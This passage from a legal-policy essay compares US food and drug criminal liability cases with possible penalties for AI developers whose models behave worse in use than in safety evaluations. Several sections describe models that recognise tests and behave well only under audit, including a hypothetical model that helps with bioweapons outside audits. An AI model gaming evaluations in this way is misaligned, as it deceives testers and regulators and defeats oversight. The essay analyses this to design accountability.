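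The court returned to the question 32 years later in the case of John Park, who ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found the same problem in the Baltimore warehouse in late 1971, and the FDA wrote to Park again. Park asked the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. In March 1972 inspectors found the Baltimore warehouse cleaner but still contaminated. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, where the jury convicted him on five counts, and he was fined $50 on each.

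An appeals court ordered a new trial, on the ground that the jury should have had to find some "wrongful action" by Park himself. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Managers, wrote Chief Justice Burger (1975), in *United States v. Park*, have a duty to look for violations and correct them, and above all a duty to set up measures that prevent them. A manager who has the power to stop a violation and does not use it has "caused" it in the sense of section 331. That gives the test now known as the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The prosecutor must prove that

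- the company violated the Act;
- the manager's position carried responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it; and
- the manager failed to do so.

A job title alone is not enough for liability, but Park had conceded on the stand that he was responsible for "any result which occurs in our company". His defence was that he had delegated sanitation to dependable people. Burger thought the 1970 letter was proper evidence against this defence because it showed Park already knew his system of delegation was unreliable.

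Justice Potter Stewart dissented, though he agreed with much of the majority's account of the law. He read the majority as setting a negligence standard, under which a manager is guilty only if he failed to take reasonable care. But he objected that the trial judge had told the jury to convict if Park was "responsible", without explaining the word. Stewart reasonably called this a tautology, since it left the jurors to decide for themselves what made a manager guilty.

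### Impossibility and the supplier's guaranty

A manager can argue in defense that they were powerless to prevent or correct the violation. According to Burger, the Act requires the "highest standard of foresight and vigilance" but not what is "objectively impossible". The manager must produce some evidence of powerlessness, and the prosecutor must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the manager had the power to prevent or correct the violation.

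Courts have interpreted this defence narrowly. Burger remarked that Park might still have been able to keep 16 warehouses clean even if nobody could supervise 874 shops day to day. In *United States v. Starr* (1976), a company's secretary-treasurer had ordered the janitor, in front of an FDA inspector, to deal with mice in the warehouse. The janitor disobeyed and told the inspectors so at the next inspection. The government still prosecuted the secretary-treasurer, and the appeals court rejected the impossibility defence.

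Dealers have a more dependable protection under section 333. A dealer who receives a product in good faith escapes the misdemeanour penalties by producing a signed guaranty from the supplier that the product is not adulterated or misbranded. Giving a false guaranty is a prohibited act under section 331 of the U.S. Code, unless the person who gave it had relied on a similar guaranty from someone further up the chain. This passes responsibility back towards whoever could have known. However, the supplier must reside in the United States, so a guaranty from the Chinese exporter would not have helped the Millers.

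This arrangement would suit companies that build apps on another developer's model. The app maker could ask for a signed statement that the model behaves in use as it did in its safety evaluation, and the developer would be liable if the statement was false. That seems better than exempting everyone except the developer, because it gives app makers a reason to ask for the statement. It would work less well for an app maker that retrains the model or adds its own safety claims. The Supreme Court noted a similar complication in Dotterweich's case, where the dealer had put its own label on the drugs, but did not resolve it.

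### Prison for the DeCosters

Park paid $250. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter each paid $100,000 and received three months in prison.

Jack owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with about five million laying hens, and Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006 some of the company's tests of its hens and barns came back positive for salmonella, and positive results became more frequent until 2010. Between 2006 and July 2010 Quality Egg tested its eggs only once, in April 2009, after an outbreak at a restaurant that bought them, and the result was negative. No rule required more testing until July 2010, when a new federal regulation required large producers to test their eggs or divert them after a positive result in the barns. By then a national outbreak was under way. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 people ill that year.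 FDA inspectors who visited in August found rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters.

The DeCosters pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. Prosecutors agreed that they had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated. The DeCosters agreed that they could have stopped the sales if they had known. They also agreed that the judge could sentence them on facts he found more likely than not to be true, a much lower standard of proof than a jury would have applied at trial.

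In 2016 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld the prison terms two to one. In the lead opinion, which DeCoster and DeCoster reprint, Judge Diana Murphy held that the men were going to prison for their own failure to prevent the violation. They knew about conditions in the barns and should have known that the eggs needed more testing. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result but went further, reading Park's case to require negligence for every conviction of this kind. Judge C. Arlen Beam dissented because he thought prison required a guilty mind.

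The DeCosters argued that an earlier appeals court decision, and decisions by the highest courts of Pennsylvania, Georgia and Minnesota, had ruled out prison for supervisors convicted because of their positions of authority. Their own guilty pleas rested on their positions, and the judge found them negligent only at sentencing. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the disagreement between courts unresolved.

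The objection about procedure seems right. If carelessness justifies prison, a jury should have to find it before convicting. But the DeCosters were a poor example of blameless executives. They had eliminated salmonella from their Maine farms by following experts' advice, and conceded that they had not carried out the same measures effectively in Iowa.

### The case against the doctrine

The industry groups PhRMA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued for the DeCosters in their *Brief for Amici Curiae* (2015). They mainly object that the doctrine punishes people who have done nothing wrong. Beyond the sentence, the government can also exclude a convicted drug executive from federal health programmes, which effectively ends a career in health care.

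They also argue that the doctrine is a poor deterrent. A negligence rule already punishes careless managers, so strict liability adds only those who took every reasonable precaution, and threatening them would achieve nothing or make them excessively cautious. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the economic result that the brief cites in support holds the level of activity fixed, and so leaves out whether the company should be selling the product at all. The result also assumes that a court can tell who was careful, but a large company holds most of the evidence about that itself.

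The government relied on this difficulty in Park's case, arguing that a senior manager usually knows about a problem in general terms but not in detail, so proving knowledge of the specific violation would be impractical. Judges have given other reasons for the doctrine: consumers cannot inspect what they buy, managers choose to take their jobs, and a company may treat its own fines as an ordinary business expense. These are good reasons for holding managers to a demanding standard, but they do not explain why a manager who met that standard should still be guilty.

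The doctrine's vague reach is harder to defend. Frankfurter left the limits to prosecutors' good sense, and in 1986 a federal trial court said that a low position did not excuse even shop clerks. DeCoster and DeCoster argued that almost anyone between the chief executive and the shop floor is a potential defendant.

In practice prosecutors have been selective. In Park's case the government promised not to prosecute managers who were unaware of a problem and could not have been expected to know about it. PhRMA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce themselves say that most defendants in the following decades had known about the violation or taken part in it. In 2011 the FDA dropped its guideline that managers should ordinarily have had notice before it recommended prosecuting them. The DeCosters mention two prison sentences from that year, one of 17 days and one of nine months. The nine-month sentence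 rested on evidence of personal misconduct.

### The 2025 executive order

Federal policy has since turned against crimes without a mental element. On 9 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, which calls strict liability offences "disfavored" and says new regulations with criminal penalties should specify the mental state required for each element. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says prosecutors should give priority to people who knowingly break regulations and cause significant harm. *Changes in Approach to Criminal Liability*, by the lawyers Johnson, Bienvenu and colleagues, adds that the order encourages agencies to use civil or administrative enforcement for strict liability offences instead.

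The order does not change the FDCA. Only Congress can repeal the misdemeanour, and a later president could reverse the policy. It is also debatable how far the order applies to the statute's own ban on adulterated food, as opposed to a regulation such as the egg rule. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *Is This the Death Knell of Strict Liability Crimes*, expected a direct effect on agencies' ability to bring criminal charges, while Latham & Watkins (2025) thought the practical impact might be limited.

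Prosecutors still use section 331. TRAC's *Prohibited acts* lists 32 prosecutions and 44 convictions under the section from October 2025, when the fiscal year began, through May 2026. The counts include both managers who knew nothing of the violation and people who deliberately sold illegal drugs, so they don't show whether the order has reduced prosecutions like Park's.

The order makes it unlikely that a federal agency will create a no-fault crime for AI by regulation under the current administration. Congress could still create one by statute. The order also exempts national security functions, which might leave some room for rules about tests of weapons capabilities.

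### Who would answer for an AI model?

Suppose Congress made it a misdemeanour to release a model that behaves materially worse in use than it did in its safety evaluation, and applied the Park test to managers. A chief executive would probably qualify. Acme's bylaws gave Park "general and active supervision" of the business, and most chief executives have similar powers. Few AI companies have anything like 874 shops to supervise, and the release of a major new model is the sort of decision that a chief executive can be expected to follow closely. (Florida has already brought a claim against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally, though under other law.)

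Delegation would be a weak defence for an executive who had been warned. Before releasing Muse Spark, for example, Meta received Apollo's finding that the model often recognised tests. Under the imagined statute, the finding would count as a warning, as the FDA's letter to Park did. An executive who had read Apollo's report could not easily claim to have trusted the safety team's results without question.

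Whether a head of safety has authority to prevent a violation depends on the powers of the job. At Meta, whoever can put a model in the high-risk category, or decide that its safeguards are sufficient, has that authority. A head of safety who can only write a memo to the chief executive probably does not, although someone who controls the published test report could at least correct it.

Tying liability to the power to stop a release creates a bad incentive, because a company could protect its head of safety from prosecution by taking that power away. Candidates for the job might prefer not to have it. A statute could avoid this by requiring each developer to name the person who approves a release and giving that person a legal right to refuse. It should also exclude junior staff who had no say in the decision, since Justice Frankfurter's vague phrase "responsible share" might otherwise cover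 the engineer who ran the test.

### When the model games the test by itself

The violation would not be impossible to prevent just because the model learned to recognise tests on its own. Salmonella is common in birds, and nobody put it in the DeCosters' eggs, but the court still asked what the DeCosters could have done about it.

The defence fails if the developer's own tests reveal the problem before release, because the manager can then delay the release. It should also fail if the developer did not look for the problem but a known method would have found it, such as giving the model the same request with and without signs of a test.

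The difficult case is a model that hides its behaviour from every method available at the time. The manager could not have detected this, but could have prevented the violation by not releasing the model. If a court accepted that reasoning, no AI manager could plead impossibility. Park's case does not settle this question, because known measures could have kept the rats out.

The answer could reasonably depend on the penalty. Fining the company for a gap nobody could have found gives it a reason to hold back models it doesn't understand, which may be desirable if those models are dangerous. Convicting a manager for the same gap is much harder to justify. For individuals, the defence should succeed if a competent tester using the best methods then available would have missed the problem. That would make the manager's offence close to negligence, which is how Stewart and Gruender read the existing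 law.

### Would developers test less?

The most serious practical objection to no-fault liability is that it would discourage testing, since a developer that looks for problems creates evidence against itself. Whether it would discourage testing depends on how likely outsiders are to find the problems anyway.

Let p be the chance that a model behaves worse in use than in the standard evaluation, and q the chance that an outsider discovers this after release. An extra test that would reveal the gap costs c, fixing the model costs R, and the fine is F. If the test always finds the gap and the developer always fixes it, testing is cheaper than taking the risk when

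c + pR < pqF.

With invented figures of p = 10%, c = $1 million, R = $10 million and F = $100 million, testing costs $2 million on average. Not testing costs $10 million × q, so the developer should test if outsiders have more than a 20% chance of finding the gap. If the law punished only knowing violations, a developer that did not test would not know about the gap and would pay no fine, so the threat of a fine would never make testing worthwhile. On this point, the objection applies more strongly to a rule based on knowledge than to strict liability.

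It does have force where outsiders rarely discover anything, as is likely when a company runs its model only on its own servers. A prosecutor may then learn of the gap mainly from internal test records, so keeping them raises q. A law could reduce this effect by sparing a developer that reports and promptly corrects a gap it finds through its own testing.

An offence that depended on the developer's own published results would also leave a loophole, because the easiest way to comply would be to test and publish very little.

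The DeCosters' case suggests that the threat of liability is not enough even without such a loophole. Quality Egg was subject to the FDCA misdemeanour throughout the years when its barns tested positive, yet it tested its eggs only once before a regulation required it to do more.

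## When intent must be proved

The misdemeanour that put the DeCosters in prison becomes a felony if the offender acted "with the intent to defraud or mislead" or already has a final conviction under the same section. Section 333 of the U.S. Code sets the maximum penalty for the felony at three years in prison, a $10,000 fine or both. The general fines statute raises the maximum fine to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation.

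In 2012 Congress added a much heavier penalty, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, for anyone who knowingly and intentionally adulterates a drug in a way that has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. It would apply to someone who mixed the cheap substitute into heparin, but not to someone who put melamine in milk, because it does not cover food.

### A felony without intent

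The repeat offence is unusual because it requires no proof of a guilty mind. Richard Marschall, a naturopath in Washington state, had lost his licence and had two earlier convictions under the FDCA. In March 2020 he advertised a $140 kit on Facebook, the "Dynamic Duo", as protection against viruses including the new coronavirus. It contained a bottle of garlic extract and a bottle of starch from larch trees. An undercover FDA agent bought a kit. Its leaflet still described Marschall as a naturopathic doctor, and neither product was on the FDA's list of registered drugs, so a jury found the kit misbranded. The judge sentenced him to eight months in prison.

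Marschall argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the labelling was false, or was at least reckless about it. Writing for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Marschall*, Collins (2023) rejected this argument because Congress wrote an intent requirement into one half of the felony provision and left it out of the other. Collins also thought that an earlier conviction serves much the same purpose as proof of intent, presumably because someone already convicted knows what the law requires. That reasoning is fair to Marschall but would be much less fair to a company that broke the rule twice for unrelated reasons.

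### Deceiving the inspector rather than the buyer

A developer that games a safety evaluation deceives the tester first. The customers may be perfectly happy with what they get.

James Bradshaw sold steroids by post, without prescriptions, mostly to athletes. Two buyers testified that he had sent them exactly what they ordered and had not misled them, so Bradshaw argued that he had committed only the misdemeanour. But he had labelled his packages as vitamins, used false names, and misled Florida's drug authorities to get a wholesaler's permit. In *United States v. Bradshaw*, Anderson (1988) held that intent to deceive a federal or state regulator was enough for the felony. Some FDCA offences, such as refusing an inspection, concern only the government, so requiring a deceived buyer would make little sense. Anderson added that Bradshaw had indirectly misled the public by misleading the agencies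 that protect it.

Three appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Cambra*, had accepted the government's view by the time the Fifth Circuit joined them in *United States v. Arlen* (1991).

The closest precedent for AI evaluations is probably *United States v. Fishman* (2d Cir. 2025), a case about racehorse doping. Seth Fishman, a vet, made performance-enhancing drugs that appealed to trainers in large part because drug tests could not detect them. The trainers knew what they were buying. Fishman and his saleswoman, Lisa Giannelli, argued that they had deceived only state racing officials, whose job is to keep races fair rather than to protect people who buy drugs.

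The judges upheld both convictions. The felony provision does not name a particular victim, and they saw no reason to add one. The deceit must only be connected to the misbranding or adulteration. That connection was easy to find here because some racing regulators ban drugs that the FDA has not approved. Fishman received 11 years in prison and Giannelli three and a half. Such terms were possible because a conspiracy charge can carry a longer sentence than the felony itself.

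The Second Circuit also cancelled the trial judge's order that Fishman pay the racetracks $25 million, because the tracks would have paid the prizes to somebody anyway. The losses fell on owners whose horses were beaten by those of Fishman's customers. By the same logic, a developer that games a leaderboard mainly harms its honest competitors.

Hull (2025), in *From Stables to Statutes*, complains that this reasoning has "no clear stopping point", and expects that other courts may limit the felony to people who deceive someone with a role in public health. The dispute would matter for AI because a government tester such as UK AISI would qualify on either view, but a private contractor such as Apollo might not, and a public leaderboard such as Arena would be even more doubtful. Private contractors do much of the outside testing, so a statute on AI should name them as possible targets of the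 deceit instead of leaving the question to the courts.

### Knowledge and a connected deceit

If deceiving a regulator satisfies the intent requirement, nearly every deliberate violation could become a felony. People who knowingly break a rule seldom announce it, so in some sense almost all of them are evading the regulator. Courts have therefore required a link between the deceit and the violation.

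The leading case is *United States v. Mitcheltree* (Baldock, 1991). JoAnn Mitcheltree started selling MDMA (ecstasy) in 1985, before federal drug law validly covered it, so prosecutors charged her with selling a drug that lacked the required labels. They argued that she had meant to deceive the police in Dallas, Plano and Oklahoma City. The court found no evidence connecting the missing labels with any plan to mislead the police, who were carrying out ordinary drug investigations. It did find enough evidence that she had meant to mislead the strangers who would eventually buy the drug from her customers. But the jury might have convicted her on the theory about the police, so the court ordered a new trial.

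Baldock required some knowledge of the misbranding and a deceit connected to it. He took the first requirement partly from Magill (1990), in *United States v. Hiland*, a case about an intravenous product for premature babies, where the court treated knowledge of a fraud's essential nature as part of the intent to defraud. Together these requirements would protect an AI developer that hid something irrelevant to its safety violation. For example, if a company lied to a regulator about where it got its training data, and its model also turned out to refuse fewer dangerous requests in use than in tests, the lie might well be illegal but would not make the safety violation a felony.

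The link between a violation and an intent to mislead can be simple. Gary Ellis admitted that he had failed to register a plant that made the drug GHB, but argued in *United States v. Ellis* (2003) that he had not done so to mislead anyone. According to Hull, the Fourth Circuit upheld his felony conviction because the evidence supported a finding that he intended to mislead the FDA by failing to register.

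Testers can commit the felony too. In *United States v. Industrial Laboratories Company*, the case behind Doyle (1972), a laboratory had tested a veterinary drug bound for Canada. The Canadian buyer asked for extra tests to meet a new national standard. The laboratory agreed and later reported that it had done the tests, but it had not. A jury convicted the company and its chief chemist, but the appeals court found the judge's instructions inadequate. They should have required the jury to find that the defendants knew the tests had not been done and lied about them to mislead the buyer and the Canadian authorities. An AI evaluation contractor that invented results would be in much the same position as the laboratory.

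### How much the lie has to matter

Jack Watkins made nutritional supplements and admitted he knew some of his labels were false. One product contained L-carnitine instead of the acetyl L-carnitine on its label, and two others contained a chromium compound other than the one listed. He said the substitutions made no real difference. The government replied that this was irrelevant because he knew the labels were wrong.

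In *United States v. Watkins*, McKeown (2002) let Watkins withdraw his guilty plea, holding that a lie supports the felony only if it is material. A lie is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it when deciding what to do, or if the liar has reason to know the recipient would. McKeown argues that nobody can intend to mislead without expecting someone to rely on the statement. The rule may not hold everywhere, since one of the three judges dissented and another appeals court had read a similar provision on meat differently in 1998. It also places little burden on prosecutors at the start of a case, because an indictment need not mention materiality if the alleged facts imply it (Ninth Circuit, 2017).

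Materiality should be easy to prove when a safety test decides whether a model is released. If Meta had concealed enough of Muse Spark's biology knowledge to move the model from "high risk" to "moderate", the difference would clearly be material. The Maverick score would probably be material too, because the downloadable version ranked far below the tuned one. A developer that exaggerated a general-knowledge score by half a point would have a much stronger argument that the difference was immaterial.

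### The Peanut Corporation of America

In the best-known modern prosecution for faking food safety results, the company had a laboratory test that its customers relied on and a schedule that left little time for testing.

Stewart Parnell owned and ran the Peanut Corporation of America, which made peanut products in Blakely, Georgia, for other food companies. His brother Michael managed its sales of peanut paste to Kellogg's. Many customers required each lot to come with a certificate stating that it had tested negative for bacteria.

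The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Parnell* (2018) describes how the company produced its certificates. On Stewart's instructions, staff retested lots that were positive for salmonella until they got a negative result. They shipped some lots before the results arrived, and others after a confirmed positive. From September 2007 they also labeled samples from one lot with the numbers of future lots, so that Kellogg's next order would already have a clean certificate. Between January 2008 and January 2009, more than 60% of the lots of paste for Kellogg's had no bacterial test. When shipped paste later tested positive, nobody told Kellogg's.

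Putting one lot's results on another lot's certificate is much like testing one model and releasing another. Retesting works like the private testing of many variants on a leaderboard. Suppose a test detects salmonella in a contaminated lot 80% of the time. A single test misses it 20% of the time, but the chance of at least one negative result in five tests is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Each negative result is genuine. The certificate is misleading because it leaves out the positive ones.

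In 2009 federal authorities traced a national salmonella outbreak to the Blakely plant. A government doctor testified that it had caused 714 known illnesses and 166 hospital admissions. The Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case* gives an estimated total of more than 22,000 cases and nine deaths. Prosecutors agreed not to tell the jury about the deaths, which they did not need to prove because the felony does not require that anyone be harmed.

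Emails were decisive against Mary Wilkerson, the quality assurance manager. She told an FDA agent that she was not aware of any other positive results in 2008. But that June she had told colleagues to hold a shipment because it had tested presumptively positive. Later that month she wrote to the manager of another plant that Blakely had a salmonella problem "at least every other week if not every week", though product came back clean when a different laboratory retested it. The jury convicted her of obstructing justice. The government's case against the Parnells also included testimony from two former plant managers, Samuel Lightsey and Daniel Kilgore, who had taken part in the scheme and said the certificates were false.

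The jury convicted Stewart on 67 of 68 counts. *Parnell v. United States* (Carnes, 2025) records that it convicted Michael of selling misbranded food but acquitted him on 12 counts of selling adulterated food. Juries do not give reasons, but a plausible explanation is that Michael plainly knew the certificates were false, while it was less clear what he knew about the peanut paste. A prosecutor in an AI case might likewise find it easier to prove that an executive knew a test report was false than that the executive knew the model was dangerous.

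The judge sentenced Stewart to 28 years in prison, Michael to 20 and Wilkerson to five. A week later, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company Officials Sentenced to Prison*, Kilgore received six years and Lightsey three. The brothers' terms were so long because the jury had also convicted them of mail and wire fraud, which carry up to 20 years per count, and because the judge took their customers' losses into account. He attributed more than $100 million of those losses to Stewart. In August 2025 an appeals court rejected the brothers' argument that their lawyers should have tried to move the trial elsewhere.

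### Wilful blindness

The Peanut Corporation kept records of its positive salmonella tests, which helped to convict its managers. A more cautious executive might try to avoid learning about any contamination.

Courts treat this kind of wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. A manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. He missed the French company's US patent and gave a favourable opinion. The court held that a person is wilfully blind if he

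- believes there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
- takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

When intent must be proved, carelessness or recklessness is not enough. The lawyer was in a position much like that of an outside evaluator who receives a model to test but isn't told about the one behaviour that its developer is worried about.

Wilful blindness replaces only the proof of knowledge. A prosecutor would still have to show that the defendant meant to mislead someone.

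### What a company knows

Courts determine a company's intent from the intent of its employees. Under federal law, a company is generally guilty of an employee's crime if the employee was doing their job and acted at least partly for the company's benefit. The dishonesty of one employee, such as the head of evaluations, can therefore be enough to make the company guilty.

Intent is harder to prove when the relevant facts are spread among several people. Suppose an AI company's evaluation team knows that a model recognises tests, and the policy team, which has never seen those findings, tells regulators that the test results reflect ordinary use. The evaluation team has never seen what the company tells regulators. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, an appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. On that approach,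 the AI company would have known that its statement was false.

Courts have been reluctant to infer an intent to deceive from the combined knowledge of several innocent people, so a prosecutor would normally look for at least one person who knew the truth and wanted to create a false impression. A company could therefore benefit from keeping its evaluators away from the people who write its reports. If emails showed that management had separated them to avoid liability, the separation would be good evidence of wilful blindness.

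### When nobody taught the model to cheat

A developer whose model learned to recognise tests can argue that there was no intent, because no employee wanted or designed the behaviour and the model is not a person.

Yavar Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that ordinary tests of intent fail when nobody can explain an AI system's decisions, and proposes relaxing them for systems that work with little human supervision. Mihailis Diamantis (2020), in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, argues that the law should sometimes treat a company as intending the decisions its automated systems reach, since otherwise companies could escape liability by replacing employees with software. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, prefer to apply objective standards to the people who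 design and use an AI system. One of their suggestions is to presume that these people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

A presumption of intent could work in a civil case, but probably not for a felony. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. A jury may infer intent from the evidence, but the prosecution has to prove it.

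Meta's model Muse Spark illustrates a different problem with Diamantis's proposal. The model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned Apollo and cited being tested as a reason to behave well. If a court attributed that reasoning to Meta, Meta would have intended to mislead Apollo even before any employee had read it. The rule would make companies guilty of a felony even if they had done nothing worse than fail to spot a problem.

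A court would rarely need to decide what the model intended. As in the Blakely salmonella case, a prosecutor could focus on what people at the company knew, in this case when they decided to release the model or approved the test report. If the model learned to cheat by itself, the company has a good defense against a charge of building a cheating model, but not against a charge of vouching for a model it knew was cheating.

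The FDCA has no offence between the no-fault misdemeanour and the felony. A company might reward its models heavily for good test results, realise that this could well teach them to recognise tests, and carry on. That is closer to recklessness than to intent. A legislature could create an intermediate offence for AI developers who consciously ignore a serious risk of this kind.

### Four developers

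An AI statute could have three tiers. The lowest would be the misdemeanour described earlier, for releasing a model that behaves materially worse in use than in its safety evaluation. The same release would be a felony if the developer intended to defraud or mislead. The most serious offence, based on the 2012 drug penalty, would apply to anyone who knowingly and intentionally builds such a model, if the model is reasonably likely to cause death or serious injury.

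Suppose four companies each release a model that refuses to help with biological weapons during audits but often helps with them in ordinary use.

| What the developer did | Misdemeanour | Felony | Most serious offence | Evidence that would matter most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained the model to detect audits | Yes | Yes | Yes, if serious harm is likely | Training data and reward code |
| Learned that the model detects audits and released it silently | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Who received the finding, and when |
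| Avoided finding out | Yes | Only if wilfully blind and meaning to mislead | No | Cancelled tests and instructions not to look |
| Tested carefully and missed it | Yes for the company, perhaps not for its managers | No | No | Test plans and results from before the release |

A developer that trained its model to refuse only during audits has left evidence in its own code, because somebody had to label which conversations look like audits. The company might say the labels were part of an experiment, and researchers such as Hubinger and colleagues do plant hidden behaviour in models to study it. But an experiment does not explain why the company released the model to the public and told the auditor nothing.

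For the silent developer, knowledge is easy to prove, so the dispute would be about intent. Proving intent depends largely on what the company said. The Second Circuit observed that a seller can leave information off a label without meaning to mislead a particular agency, while a false label makes that intent easier to infer. A developer that told a regulator its test results were representative would be in serious trouble. One that published only its scores could contest intent more easily, although the judge in Fishman's trial told the jury that people can mislead by "omitting or concealing material facts". The best protection against the felony would be disclosure, such as Meta's publication of Apollo's finding about test awareness.

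The silent developer probably would not be guilty of the most serious offence, because it did not build the behaviour on purpose. That seems too lenient if the company knew that people were likely to die. Sanlu's chairwoman received a life sentence for similar conduct. A statute could cover this case by punishing companies that knowingly release a system with the behaviour, as well as those that knowingly build one.

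The developer that avoided finding out is the hardest to convict of the felony, so a sensible executive who wanted to game an evaluation would try to look like one. Prosecutors found nobody at Quality Egg who knew about the contaminated eggs, and the DeCosters pleaded guilty only to misdemeanours. Under the *Global-Tech* test, skipping an evaluation would not be enough to show wilful blindness. Ending a contractor's work after a worrying first result, or telling staff not to read the model's reasoning, would look much worse. Even then, a prosecutor would also need a misleading statement, such as an assurance that the company had "found no evidence" of test awareness.

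The careful developer should have nothing to fear from a felony based on intent. It might, though, from the rule that convicted Marschall. Suppose it has a 5% chance of missing a gap in each release, and makes 12 releases over several years. The chance of at least two misses is

1 − 0.95¹² − 12 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹ ≈ 12%.

If every miss led to a conviction, and the first conviction became final before the second violation, about one in eight careful developers would commit a felony even though no one there acted dishonestly. An AI statute should either leave out the repeat offence or limit it to a developer that failed to fix the problem behind its first conviction.

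## Who must do the testing and prove safety

The penalties described so far apply after a product has gone on sale, and the government has to prove the violation. The law treats ordinary food this way. A dairy can sell milk without permission, and the milk stays on the shelves unless someone can show that it is adulterated. New drugs, however, need premarket approval. The maker must first give the FDA evidence that the drug is safe and effective, and may not sell it if that evidence is missing or unclear.

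The choice of rule matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose developers want to release 100 AI models, of which 10 are dangerous. Testing correctly classifies 60 of them and leaves 40 unclear, of which 4 are dangerous and 36 harmless. Under the food rule all 40 go on sale, and under the drug rule none do. The drug rule is better if a dangerous model does more than nine times as much harm as a harmless one does good. That condition is easily met if the danger is an engineered epidemic, but not if it is a chatbot being rude to users.

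### How the burden moved to drug makers

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the government could not review a product before sale and had to prove each violation in court. In a 1914 case about bleached flour, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to show that the flour might injure somebody who ate it, not just that a miller had added a poisonous substance. False claims of a cure were even harder to punish, because a 1912 amendment required proof that the seller meant to defraud.

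In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as Elixir Sulfanilamide. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a toxic industrial solvent, and added raspberry flavour. The company checked the product's taste, smell and appearance, but not whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling an untested drug was legal, so the FDA could seize the stock only because the company had called it an "elixir", a name for drugs that contain alcohol, when it contained none.

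The FDCA, passed the next year, required the maker of a new drug to send the government an application with reports of its safety tests before selling it. The government could refuse the application if the maker had not done "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". But the application took effect automatically if officials did nothing for 60 days, which they could extend to 180, so the FDA still had to act in time to stop a sale.

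In 1960 an American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence thin and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Thalidomide did not go on general sale in the United States at the time, but the company had already given it to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called research.

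In 1962, Congress replaced the waiting period with a requirement that the FDA approve each new drug before sale. The maker had to supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies, and testimonials from satisfied doctors no longer counted. In a controlled study, researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who get a placebo or another treatment. Congress also applied the standard to drugs cleared since 1938, and by the mid-1980s the FDA had found that about 1,050 of some 3,400 products did not work as claimed. Doctors had been prescribing many of them for decades. This is probably the best evidence for making sellers prove their claims, since most of those manufacturers presumably believed in their products.

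### Ingredients "generally recognized as safe"

The law on food additives mixes the two rules. Since 1958, a company that wants to put a new chemical in food has had to get the FDA's approval and show with reasonable certainty that the intended use is harmless. Congress did not want the FDA to spend its time reviewing familiar ingredients such as vinegar, so it exempted any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS).

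A company may decide for itself that its ingredient qualifies and start selling it without telling anyone. Under a 2016 FDA rule, notifying the agency is voluntary. A company that sends a notice and dislikes the FDA's questions can ask the agency to stop its evaluation, and may then sell the ingredient anyway.

In *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (2013), Neltner and colleagues examined who had judged the ingredient's safety in 451 voluntary notices to the FDA. An employee of the manufacturer made the judgment in 22% of them, an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer in 13%, and an expert panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consultants in 64%. Because the notices were voluntary, these figures cover only companies that were willing to show the FDA their work.

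In 2022 about 390 people fell ill after eating a frozen lentil dish from the American company Daily Harvest. The suspected cause was tara flour, a protein-rich powder made from the seeds of a South American tree. Two years later the FDA announced that the flour did not qualify as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), which made it an unapproved additive. Most experts had never heard of the flour, so it is hard to see how they could have generally recognized it as safe.

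In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending this self-certification, and the agency then added a proposal for mandatory notices to its rulemaking agenda. Mandatory notices would end the secrecy but would not by themselves shift the burden of proof, because an agency that receives a notice may still have to find a reason to object.

AI developers currently release models on their own judgement, as Meta did with Muse Spark. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by companies or by vendors they select. This slightly overstates the case, since UK AISI also tests models, but it is accurate for the decision to release a model.

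Some exemption for AI would still be sensible, because a regulator that reviewed every small model and minor update would have no time for the dangerous ones. GRAS shows that anyone who claims the exemption should have to do so publicly and attach the evidence.

### The maker holds the data

When a seller must prove that its product is safe, it also designs the tests, runs them and keeps the records, even though it has the most to gain from a favorable result.

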